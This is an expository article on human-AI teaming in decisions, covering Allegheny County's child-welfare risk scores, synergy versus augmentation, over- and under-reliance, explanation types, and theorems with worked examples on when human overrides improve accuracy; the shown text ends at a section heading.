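# Human-AI teaming in decisions: explanations, human oversight and the limits of full automation

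## How people and algorithms share a decision

In human-AI teaming, a computer program assesses a case and a person makes the final decision, or can at least change it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious patch, or a loan officer sees a predicted chance of default. Researchers tend to call the program "AI" whether it is a simple weighted formula or a large language model. Wildeman (2026) reports in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that governments now widely use risk scores, which rank cases by the predicted chance of a bad outcome. Researchers study whether people decide better with the program's advice, whether giving reasons for the advice helps, and when a person adds anything to a decision the machine could make alone.

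### One hotline report, four ways to decide

A teacher calls a child-protection hotline to report that a seven-year-old has come to school hungry and unwashed for three weeks. A call screener must either send an investigator to the family ("screen in") or close the report ("screen out"). An unnecessary investigation seriously intrudes on a family, but closing the report may leave a child in danger. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has made this decision in several ways, and researchers have studied it at length.

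Until August 2016, Allegheny County's screeners decided without an assessment tool whether to investigate a report. They had to review relevant public records on a family's history, but they could not get through everything and often disagreed with one another. In a summary of research on its later tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) states that screeners ordered an investigation in nearly 50% of the lowest-risk reports and closed about 25% of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here presumably means the score the later algorithm would have given. If so, the figures show how often screeners' decisions differed from the algorithm's scores, but do not by themselves show how often the screeners were wrong.

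Since then the screener has also consulted a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model. Its developers fitted the first version to nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, using 800 items of administrative data such as earlier referrals. The model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years and converts that estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The screener weighs the score against what the caller said before deciding.

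For some families the county has gone further and has the software make a decision that a person then checks. Under the rules in force in April 2024, if a household with a child under 16 scores 18 to 20, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number and sets the decision to screen-in. If a household scores 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the software sets the decision to screen-out. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do, but the default now stands if no one acts, whereas previously a person had to make the decision.

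The last possibility is full automation, in which the machine's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. In Allegheny County, this would mean sending an investigator whenever a score exceeded some threshold, but the county does not do this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) notes that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. Allegheny's workload does not require it either, since people there already handle more than 80 screening decisions a day. An argument for removing them would have to rest largely on accuracy, which requires comparing the person, the machine and the two together.

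### Better than the person, or better than both

That comparison has two possible standards. Augmentation means that the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, which some researchers call complementarity, means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put this in symbols. Let X be the truth about a case, H the person's unaided judgement, A the algorithm's answer and F the final decision. Synergy then requires both

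Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X),

while augmentation requires only the first inequality.

Suppose that screeners working alone decide 70% of reports correctly, the algorithm alone decides 85% correctly, and screeners who see its advice decide 80% correctly. The advice raises the screeners' accuracy by ten points, which is augmentation. But screeners with the advice are still five points less accurate than the algorithm alone, so there is no synergy. Researchers who only compare screeners with and without the tool will see the improvement and report a success. To find the shortfall, they must also test the algorithm alone on the same reports, which many studies don't do.

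The right standard depends on whether the agency may fully automate the decision. If the law requires a human decision, the agency cannot use the algorithm alone, so augmentation is the right test. If the agency could hand the decision over, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people who favour a combined system are implicitly assuming synergy, since otherwise they would use either the human or the algorithm alone, whichever performs better. Experiments have rarely found synergy.

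### Following and rejecting advice

The missing five points come from how screeners use the advice. In 1,000 reports with the same invented accuracies, the algorithm's advice would be right in 850 cases and wrong in 150.

| | Screener follows the advice | Screener rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (850) | 760: appropriate reliance | 90: under-reliance |
| Advice wrong (150) | 110: over-reliance | 40: appropriate reliance |

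Over-reliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Because the screener has only two options, rejecting wrong advice always produces the correct decision, so the total of correct decisions is 760 plus 40, or 800. An override is a final decision that goes against the AI's advice. Here the screeners made 130 overrides, of which 40 corrected an error by the algorithm and 90 introduced a new one. The net loss of 50 correct decisions accounts for the whole gap between the pair and the algorithm. The pair would outperform the algorithm only if overrides corrected more errors than they introduced.

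A screener who followed all the advice would over-rely 150 times, compared with 110 in the table, but would still get 850 reports right. A high over-reliance count is therefore a poor way to judge a team unless the under-reliance count is reported too.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It is narrower than over-reliance and is one of its causes. The table cannot isolate automation bias because it leaves out what the screener would have decided unaided. Campagner and colleagues add that decision, which gives eight patterns instead of four. They link automation bias to the pattern in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was wrong. Suppose that in the 110 cases of over-reliance, the screener would have been right unaided in 65 and wrong in 45. The advice did damage only in those 65. Suppose too that correct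 advice led the screener to the right decision on 165 reports they would otherwise have got wrong. The screener would have been right on 700 reports unaided, so the total with advice is 700 plus 165 minus 65. This is the same 800 as before, and 100 more than the screener would have got right alone.

To count such cases, researchers have to record the person's judgement before showing the AI's advice, which is called a human-first design. In an AI-first design, the person sees the advice before making a judgement, so researchers can't tell afterwards which errors the person would have made without it.

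Agencies mostly publish a cruder measure, the rate at which staff agree with the algorithm. In Allegheny County, supervisors and screeners concurred with 61% of the automatic screen-in defaults between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Staff were therefore not following the tool blindly, but the figure doesn't show whether they corrected mistakes or made new ones in the other 39% of cases, because an agreement rate counts good and bad advice alike when staff follow it.

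Someone also has to know which advice was right. A biopsy can often settle that for a scan, but at the hotline, nobody learns what an investigator would have found in a home that no investigator visited. The outcome used for the tool is a judge's order to remove the child. The department's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. But some children come to harm without a court ever hearing of it, and a removal depends on what agencies and judges do as well as on what parents do. The county's first model also predicted whether a family would be reported again, and later versions dropped this because high scores could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

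### Kinds of explanation

A score of 17 alone gives a screener no reason to follow or reject it, so designers have tried to add explanations. In this field, an explanation is anything shown on the screen alongside the AI's answer that is meant to account for that answer.

One kind of explanation highlights the features of the case that most affected the output. For the hotline report, it might list two earlier referrals as raising the score and the child's age as lowering it. On a chest X-ray, it would colour the part of the lung that counted most towards "pneumonia". Software can find such regions by blanking out one part of the image at a time and measuring how much the output changes. These explanations describe the model, but people can easily misread them as describing the family. Earlier referrals may raise a score, for example, even if a hostile neighbour made all of them.

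Another kind of explanation shows past cases that the program treats as similar to the new one, together with their outcomes. A dermatologist looking at a mole, for example, might see five earlier photographs and the laboratory's finding for each. The doctor can then judge whether the resemblance is real, which is close to what doctors already do.

A confidence score is the AI's stated probability that its answer is right, such as "fracture, 92%". If the system is well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 answers given with this score will be correct. Confidence is easy to confuse with risk. If a model puts a child's chance of being removed from home at 50%, the risk is alarming, but the model's confidence is the lowest possible for a yes-or-no forecast. A confidence score gives no reason for the answer, and Vaccaro and colleagues code it separately from explanations, but it is also meant to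 help a person decide when to follow the AI.

Narrative explanations are written in prose, usually by a language model: "The score is high mainly because the family has had three referrals in two years and the youngest child is under one." Such an explanation can be persuasive because it reads like a note from a colleague. But the program that writes it may be separate from the one that computed the score, and even when one program does both, the fluent reasons it gives may not match the calculation behind the score.

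### From Meehl to misuse and disuse

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared predictions clinicians made by weighing up patients' data in their heads with predictions made by formulas. About 20 studies had made this comparison by then, depending on how borderline cases are counted. In every one, the statistical method did at least as well as informal judgement, although many of the formulas were far from the best possible. The studies compared ways of combining information, and people could still be the ones to gather it. In one study, the formula used psychiatrists' own rather vague impressions of their patients and still did markedly better than the psychiatrists. Half a century later, Grove (2005), in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, judged that Meehl's conclusion had held up.

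Meehl also described the exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody would still rely on the formula. "Broken leg" has since become the standard name for a case in which a person rightly corrects an algorithm because of something the algorithm could not take into account. Such facts, which the person has and the algorithm lacks, are private information. A hotline screener has some on every call, because the screener has heard the allegation, while the model draws on administrative records.

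The broken-leg example is persuasive partly because the fracture is certain and its effect on an evening out is obvious. A screener who overrides a high score because the caller sounded spiteful has much weaker grounds, and one who finds such exceptions in every third report will reject a lot of correct advice.

Engineers, by contrast, came to the problem through machines that already ran by themselves. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in process plants and, to a lesser extent, on flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job, but leave the operator whatever tasks they could not think how to automate. One of these is to take over when something goes wrong, which calls for more skill than usual from someone whose skill has faded for lack of practice. The other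 is to monitor. Experiments on vigilance had shown that when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching it for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even when the human is not tired. If the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, a human has no clear grounds for judging which of those decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

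How much of this applies to casework is open to argument. A hotline supervisor considers one report at a time rather than monitoring a dial continuously, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are free of time pressure. The objection about monitoring also assumes that the decision can be fully specified for the computer, which does not hold in a broken-leg case. A supervisor who knows what the caller said can check the default against information the model never had, without needing to out-calculate it, but one who has only the same records as the model is in the position Bainbridge described. *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30* (Baxter and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three domains to argue that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

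In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the two opposite failures their usual names, misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) used both terms in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, and noted that research had found both failures to be common. Misuse and disuse correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance, but disuse also includes leaving the machine switched off, which a screener with a compulsory score cannot do.

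Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which they attributed to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose that 100 cases in 10,000 are dangerous, and that an alarm catches 95 of them but also goes off in 5% of the safe ones. It will sound for 95 dangerous cases and 495 safe ones, so about five in six alarms will be false. Operators who learn to ignore it are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will miss dangerous cases. Parasuraman and Riley called it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a function without regard to its effect on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation, and both misuse and disuse become more likely.

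## Theory: when adding a person raises accuracy

In the invented hotline figures, the screeners did worse than the algorithm because only 40 of their 130 overrides were right. Campagner and colleagues prove that when the AI is the more accurate partner in a yes-or-no decision, synergy depends mainly on the share of overrides that are right. They also count the overrides in seven sets of medical decisions, which shows where real doctors gained or lost accuracy.

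### Eight patterns and the override condition

The table shows how often each of the eight patterns of right and wrong answers occurred in two of the seven datasets. In one, 12 radiologists in Italy classified knee lesions on MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from 504 video clips using a real AI tool (first reported in Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*).

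| First judgement | AI's advice | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |
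| Total | | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

Write RWR for the share of cases in which the first judgement was right, the advice wrong and the final decision right, and label the other patterns in the same way. Then

final accuracy = WWR + WRR + RWR + RRR

AI accuracy = WRW + WRR + RRW + RRR

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

final − AI = (RWR − WRW) + (WWR − RRW).

If the person never changes a first judgement that matches the advice, WWR and RRW are zero, and the difference is RWR − WRW, the right overrides minus the wrong ones. The pair therefore beats the AI only if more than half of the overrides are right. When the pair beats the AI and the AI is more accurate than the person, the pair also beats the person, which is called synergy.

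If the person is the more accurate partner, the team is more accurate than the person alone only when more than half of the person's switches from a first judgement to the AI's answer are right, so WRR must exceed RWW.

People do sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share. Campagner and colleagues' Theorem 4 allows for this. Synergy occurs if and only if

RWR − WRW > RRW − WWR and WRR − RWW > RRW − WWR.

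The left-hand sides measure how well the person settled disagreements, and the right-hand side measures the net damage from abandoning shared answers. The theorem rearranges the definition of synergy, so no experiment could refute it, and it doesn't show how to make good overrides. It helps researchers trace a gain or loss to a few kinds of cases they can count.

### Knee scans and colorectal lesions

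On the knee scans, the AI was right 80% of the time and the radiologists alone 76%. When the two disagreed, the radiologists overrode the AI 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases, just under half (46%). They also abandoned an answer they had shared with the AI 12 times, and 11 of those changes were for the worse. They made 46 fewer correct decisions than the AI would have made alone, which lowered accuracy from 80% to 77%.

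The radiologists disagreed with the AI in 507 decisions and were right in 223 of them, or 44%. They kept their own answer in 87% of these disagreements, and 46% of the answers they kept were right. If they had chosen at random which answers to keep, about 44% would have been right, so they could hardly tell which disagreements they were right about.

The endoscopists did much better. Of their 1,205 overrides, 954 (79%) were right, although they had been right in only 58% of disagreements. Accuracy with the AI was 80%, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 77% for the endoscopists alone, so the gain over the better partner was about three points. That gain came partly from switches to the AI's answer, of which 60% were right.

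Some of the gain may not have come from the AI's advice. In 418 decisions, the endoscopists initially gave the same answer as the AI but later rejected it, and they were right to do so in 245. They can't have been following the AI in those cases. Perhaps they had second thoughts, which doctors might also have without AI.

### The dominance trap

Synergy appeared in three of the seven datasets. The table's last column covers only cases where the first judgement and the advice differed.

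| Dataset | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
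| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

The AI was more accurate than the doctors in all four failures and less accurate in all three successes. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can prevent synergy because people fail to notice when it is wrong. They suggest that a strong AI may also make people rely on it too much and stop intervening.

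The counts fit the first explanation better than the second. In the four failures, doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 47% in the colorectal study. The doctors in the four failures intervened often, but too many of their interventions were in the wrong cases.

Arithmetic partly explains why adding a person can lower accuracy. An AI that is more accurate than the person must be right in more than half of their disagreements, so a person who overrides it indiscriminately will lose accuracy. Raising accuracy also gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose a doctor catches 60% of an AI's errors. If the AI is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, the doctor catches 180 errors and can reject up to 179 correct answers, about a quarter of them, and still raise accuracy. If the AI is right in 950 cases, the doctor catches only 30 errors and can reject at most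 29 correct answers, or 3%.

Campagner and colleagues state that these were not controlled tests. Nobody varied the AI's accuracy while keeping the doctors and the task the same, and the datasets differ in disease, specialty and type of image. Five of the seven used a simulated AI. The largest gain, nine points on spinal X-rays, comes from only 12 images. The pooled experiments are a better test of whether relative skill matters in general.

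### Where right overrides come from

A person who is good at the task overall may still not raise accuracy, because a correct override requires being right where the AI is wrong. One way to be right in those cases is to have information the AI lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, test for such information by looking at cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart. Suppose 100 hotline reports have identical records, and so identical scores, and the screeners who took the calls mark 30 of them as serious. If a court later removes the child in 12 of those 30 cases but in only 7 of the other 70, the screeners probably knew something that was not in the records. If the two rates are equal, the screeners' impressions added nothing.

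The test's results would be harder to interpret at a real hotline, because the screener's decision affects the outcome. But the test can find expertise that a comparison of average accuracy would miss. Alur and colleagues find that algorithms often outperform people on average even where human judgement can improve particular predictions. They also find that researchers can identify those cases in advance. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) considers the opposite result, in which experts extract nothing beyond the recorded data. An agency might then automate the prediction, or at least restrict overrides.

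The other source of improvement is errors that do not coincide, which can help even when neither the person nor the AI has much evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two flags with independent errors, it is 83.1%. If the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and makes exactly the same mistakes, its flag adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who takes it for an independent second opinion will believe the chance is 83%.

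Amin and colleagues call this double-counting correlation neglect and work out what it costs. In their model, the doctor and the AI each draw on part of a common pool of clues, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. The strength of evidence is its precision, the inverse of the variance of its error. Let the precision be τ₀ for what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H for the doctor's evidence and τ_A for the AI's, and let T be their sum. The average squared errors are then

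doctor alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

double-counting doctor with AI: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

When all three precisions are 1, the doctor and the AI each have an error of 0.50 alone. If the doctor already has 67% of the AI's clues, their combined error is 0.48, so there is synergy. If the doctor has 85% of them, the combined error is 0.52, and the doctor would have done better without the advice. A doctor who allowed correctly for the overlap would have errors of 0.46 and 0.48 respectively, both lower than when working alone.

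In this model, an ideal reasoner always adds something to the AI. But once the AI is strong enough, it does better alone than with a doctor who double-counts, if their information overlaps at all. This prediction assumes that people keep double-counting as they gain experience, and Amin and colleagues suggest that training or better screens might reduce the bias.

Allowing for overlap also requires knowing how good the AI is, but people often use a model on tasks for which nobody has checked it. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person in this position can be sure of doing better with the AI than without it, which is guaranteed augmentation, a lower bar than synergy. The guarantee holds if the AI tracks the truth at least slightly and its errors are unrelated to the person's own or tend to go the other way. If the errors tend to go the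 same way, the guarantee holds only if the AI is good enough, and the person's own information poor enough, to compensate.

Byun and Wilder then measured how strongly people's errors correlated with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. The first figure may overstate how alike people and the model are, because a surprising outcome on a yes-or-no question makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Prompts that told the model to reason differently from people often lowered the correlation but turned it negative only once. In that case, combining the two forecasts reduced the squared error by only about 6%.

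### Why no fixed rule can guarantee a gain

Two sets of theorems show that a rule for automatically combining a person's answers with an AI's can guarantee little, even when the two err in different places.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types and assume that on each type the pair's error lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's. Synergy is then impossible if neither partner's error rate varies across types, if one partner is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the person always gives the algorithm the same weight.

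In their example of success, a doctor grades disease severity from 0 to 5. The errors below are measured in grades, and the two types of patient are equally common.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor's view | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The pair wins because the doctor relies on the algorithm mainly where it is strong. With h and a for the two errors on each type, H and A for their averages and w for the weight on the doctor's view, the general condition when the algorithm is better on average is

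(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, a − h).

The doctor's weight must rise on the types of patient where the algorithm does worse relative to the doctor, by enough to make up for the algorithm's overall lead. In the example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the gain is 0.05. The same patients may be difficult for both the doctor and the algorithm, as long as they are much more difficult for one than for the other.

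However, type 2 patients were better off with the doctor alone, whose error on them was 0.35, compared with 0.46 for the doctor and algorithm together. Donahue and colleagues prove that with synergy, the pair always has a higher error than the unaided person on some type of case. If the pair beat the doctor on every type, the algorithm would have to beat the doctor on every type too, and synergy would be impossible. If the types correlate with race or income, better average accuracy may come with higher error for one group.

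These results depend on the assumption about the pair's error. If a doctor guesses one grade too high and the algorithm one grade too low, their average is exactly right and beats both, even with constant weights. The assumption fits yes-or-no decisions better, because no answer lies between yes and no.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, drop that assumption. In their model, both partners state well-calibrated probabilities, and a fixed rule turns these into a yes or a no. They prove that any rule guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate partner must in effect always follow the same partner, except when the other is completely certain.

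Following whoever is more confident can be less accurate than relying on either partner alone, even when both are calibrated. Suppose a doctor and an AI each assess the same 115 scans. Each gives a 90% chance of disease to 100 scans, of which 90 show disease, and a 33% chance to the other 15, of which 5 do. Each is therefore right on 100 scans. They agree on 90% for 85 scans, all of which show disease. On the other 30, one gives 90% and the other 33%, and 10 show disease. Following the more confident partner means answering "disease" every time, which is right on 95 scans. Following the less confident partner would be right on 105, but nobody could know this without records of how the two behave together.

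The theorem shows that every such rule fails somewhere, but not how often, so averaging two opinions may still work well in many settings. Peng and colleagues describe ways around it. One partner can make the decisions while the other steps in only when certain, as with Meehl's broken leg. The partners' errors may be independent, though this can't be assumed for a person and an algorithm. Past cases can also be used to learn which partner to trust where, which is how researchers build deferral rules. The theorem also doesn't apply when a caseworker decides using facts she knows about the family, because her decision is then not a fixed function of two probabilities.

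### Unequal costs and uncertain truth

Counting overrides as right or wrong treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that a right override prevents a harm of size b and a wrong one causes a harm of size c. If a share p of overrides are right, they do more good than harm when p × b > (1 − p) × c, that is, when

p > c/(b + c).

The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of error are equally harmful. If wrongly closing a hotline report is nine times as harmful as a needless investigation, screeners who override advice to close reduce harm overall when more than 10% of those overrides are right. When they override advice to investigate, more than 90% must be right. The radiologists' 46% could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on whether they were adding findings or dismissing them, which the eight patterns don't show.

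Identifying the patterns also requires knowing the correct answer, which is rarely possible at the hotline. Medical studies usually have a reference diagnosis, but even a small mistake in it can matter. In the study of inflammatory lesions, doctors made 4,480 decisions about only 30 cases, or roughly 150 per case. The AI alone beat the doctors with AI by 21 decisions, so one wrong reference diagnosis could reverse the result.

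### Synergy as evidence of a reliable process

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that synergy should not be a goal in itself. They start from the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. For example, a patient may have to decide whether to accept a diagnosis from a doctor who used an AI. If the doctor and the AI together have outperformed each working alone in the past, the patient has some evidence that the process is reliable.

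On this view, synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always followed a perfect AI would be perfectly reliable, even though nobody could improve on the AI. A poor doctor and a poor AI can do better together than either does alone and still be unsafe. Synergy is also measured on past cases, so the doctor cannot use it to decide whose judgement to trust about today's patient, and a model update may make the old result obsolete.

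Ferrario and colleagues also object that the usual yes-or-no test for synergy leaves out the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. They propose subtracting those resources, converted into units of accuracy at a rate each institution chooses. In the colorectal study, the gain over the endoscopists alone was about 34 correct diagnoses per 1,000 decisions. If consulting the AI added one minute to each decision, each additional correct diagnosis would take about half an hour of a specialist's time. That might be worthwhile for a possible cancer. But Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-comparison tool nearly always agree, and each extra check delays court cases for very little gain.

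They therefore advise regulators not to require synergy, since agencies would pursue a narrow target and might neglect training, monitoring and fairness between groups. This is a good argument against a mandate but a weaker one against measuring synergy. Even an agency legally required to keep a person in the decision should find out how much accuracy, if any, it loses by doing so.

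## Theory: what an explanation would have to do to help

A person improves on the AI only if most of the advice they reject is wrong. Designers add explanations to help people recognise wrong advice, but it is not obvious how an explanation could do so. The software normally computes the explanation from the same data and model as the advice, so the explanation contains no new facts about the case.

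Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this puzzle into a theorem. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees everything the model saw, knows how often each set of facts goes with each outcome, and always takes the action with the best expected result. Let x be the facts of the case, ŷ the model's prediction, z the explanation, and R the average payoff the ideal decision-maker gets from the information in brackets. Because the software computes z from x and ŷ, and ŷ from x,

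R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ) = R(x).

The explanation adds nothing, and neither does the prediction. Processing the facts can lose information about the outcome but cannot create any.

Real people are not ideal, so anyone who offers them an explanation is guessing that they have missed something in the facts they already have. The theorem also assumes that they have those facts, but a hotline screener who hasn't read the family's whole record may learn from an explanation that there were two earlier referrals. Nor does the theorem cover explanations that bring in outside material, such as a page from a medical guideline.

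### How much better the decision could become

The same reasoning limits how much an explanation can help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman give the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while doing nothing scores 0.5 either way. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are ill. Without the scans, the best policy is to biopsy nobody, which scores 0.50 per patient. If the best possible reading of the scans picks out 50 patients, of whom 37 are ill, then doing biopsies on only those 50 scores (37 + 25)/100 = 0.62 per patient. The scans can therefore raise the average score by at most 0.12.

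Suppose a doctor who sees the scans and the AI's predictions also biopsies 50 patients, but only 31 of them are ill. This doctor scores 0.56, and an explanation of the scans could add at most 0.06. A heatmap that raised the score to 0.59 would provide half the possible gain. If the doctor had started at 0.61, finding no benefit would be poor evidence against heatmaps, because there was almost no room for improvement.

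Guo, Ustun and Hullman also estimated the value of the available information at about 0.12, using real hospital records and chest X-rays. They tested four kinds of explanation, two based on important features and two on similar cases. Each was worth much less than 0.12 by itself, so a doctor would still have to get most of the information from the X-ray.

They suggest two ways explanations can help people who fall short of the ideal. An explanation may be easier to read than the case, as when a coloured patch draws a tired doctor's eye to a shadow. It may also help people judge whether the prediction is right, if they compare the highlighted features with the ones they would expect to matter. Both require some knowledge of the task. Someone who doesn't know what pneumonia looks like, for example, can't judge the coloured patch.

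The ceiling helps explain two older experiments. In one, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, which left a lot of room for improvement, and heatmaps of important words raised their accuracy by 10 points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations gave them almost no information they weren't already using, and the effects ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. But highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by seven points. Random highlights don't show which words matter, so the real heatmaps may have helped partly for some reason other than the information they gave.

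If explanations are supposed to supply information people have missed, designers first need to identify that information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures its value as R(D, V) − R(D), the amount an ideal decision-maker would gain from information V after seeing people's decisions D. In data on deepfake videos, the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgements about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions captured only 30%.

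The researchers then asked 421 people to estimate house prices and to revise each estimate after seeing an AI's. The AI used six features, two of which the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them. A standard explanation listed how many dollars each feature added or subtracted. A new version also highlighted the features that let the AI add most to what people had already worked out. Revising cut people's average error by 6.9 percentage points with the highlights, 5.9 with the standard explanation and 6.0 with no explanation. With an equally accurate AI that lacked the disguised features, the highlighted version cut it by only 5.3. The highlights therefore reduced error by about one more point, in a task designed to give the AI something to add. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea to case notes and other free text by training a language model to point out evidence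 that existing decisions have not used.

### Checking a maze and checking a risk score

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem themselves. They use a maze as their main example. If the AI only reports that a route to the exit exists, the person must trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Explanations of this kind avoid Bainbridge's "impossible task", because they let a person judge an answer they could not easily have found.

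A screener at a child-welfare hotline may see a score of 17 and the top five factors behind it. The screener can confirm that all five are true and still not know whether the child is in danger, since they are also true of many families whose children are safe. If one factor is a referral that belongs to another family, the screener has good reason to doubt the score but must still work out the right decision from scratch.

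Whether a person can check an AI's answer depends on the question as well as the style of explanation. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review is not enough to confirm that the reviewer liked the film, because the verdict may come in the last line. Even in a maze, if the proposed route crosses a wall, the person can tell that this route fails but not whether another exists. To check which of three exits is nearest, the person needs to see the shortest route to each.

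Even an AI that is usually wrong is useful if people can check its answers perfectly. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts photographs into 1,000 possible categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations let people recognise every right answer. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the AI's answer in that 10% of cases and rely on their own judgement in the rest, reaching 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Overriding the AI does no harm here because the person rejects only wrong answers.

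Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published studies by whether the explanations let people check the AI's advice. All five tasks with checkable explanations showed synergy. Of the other 24, 21 showed none, and in the remaining three, people had also achieved synergy with only the AI's advice and confidence scores. The split is suspiciously clean, however, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the studies' results were published, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

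Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that an explanation can help even if it doesn't let people check the AI's answer. For example, a note that the model is unreliable could prompt a doctor to give more weight to what only the doctor knows about the patient. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose an error, as when a lung-cancer model highlights a spot outside the lung. They think this is rare, because the reasons given for a wrong answer are often plausible, and a bad reason can accompany a right answer. The dispute is therefore largely about how often an AI's errors come with visible warning signs, which theory can't settle.

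Risk scores raise a further difficulty because some of their errors depend on future events. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI gives both the same advice, and only one borrower defaults. By the usual definition, following the advice was over-reliance in one case and appropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart beforehand. No explanation computed from those applications could remove this kind of over-reliance. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate whenever the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know at the time.

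### Over-reliance as a choice

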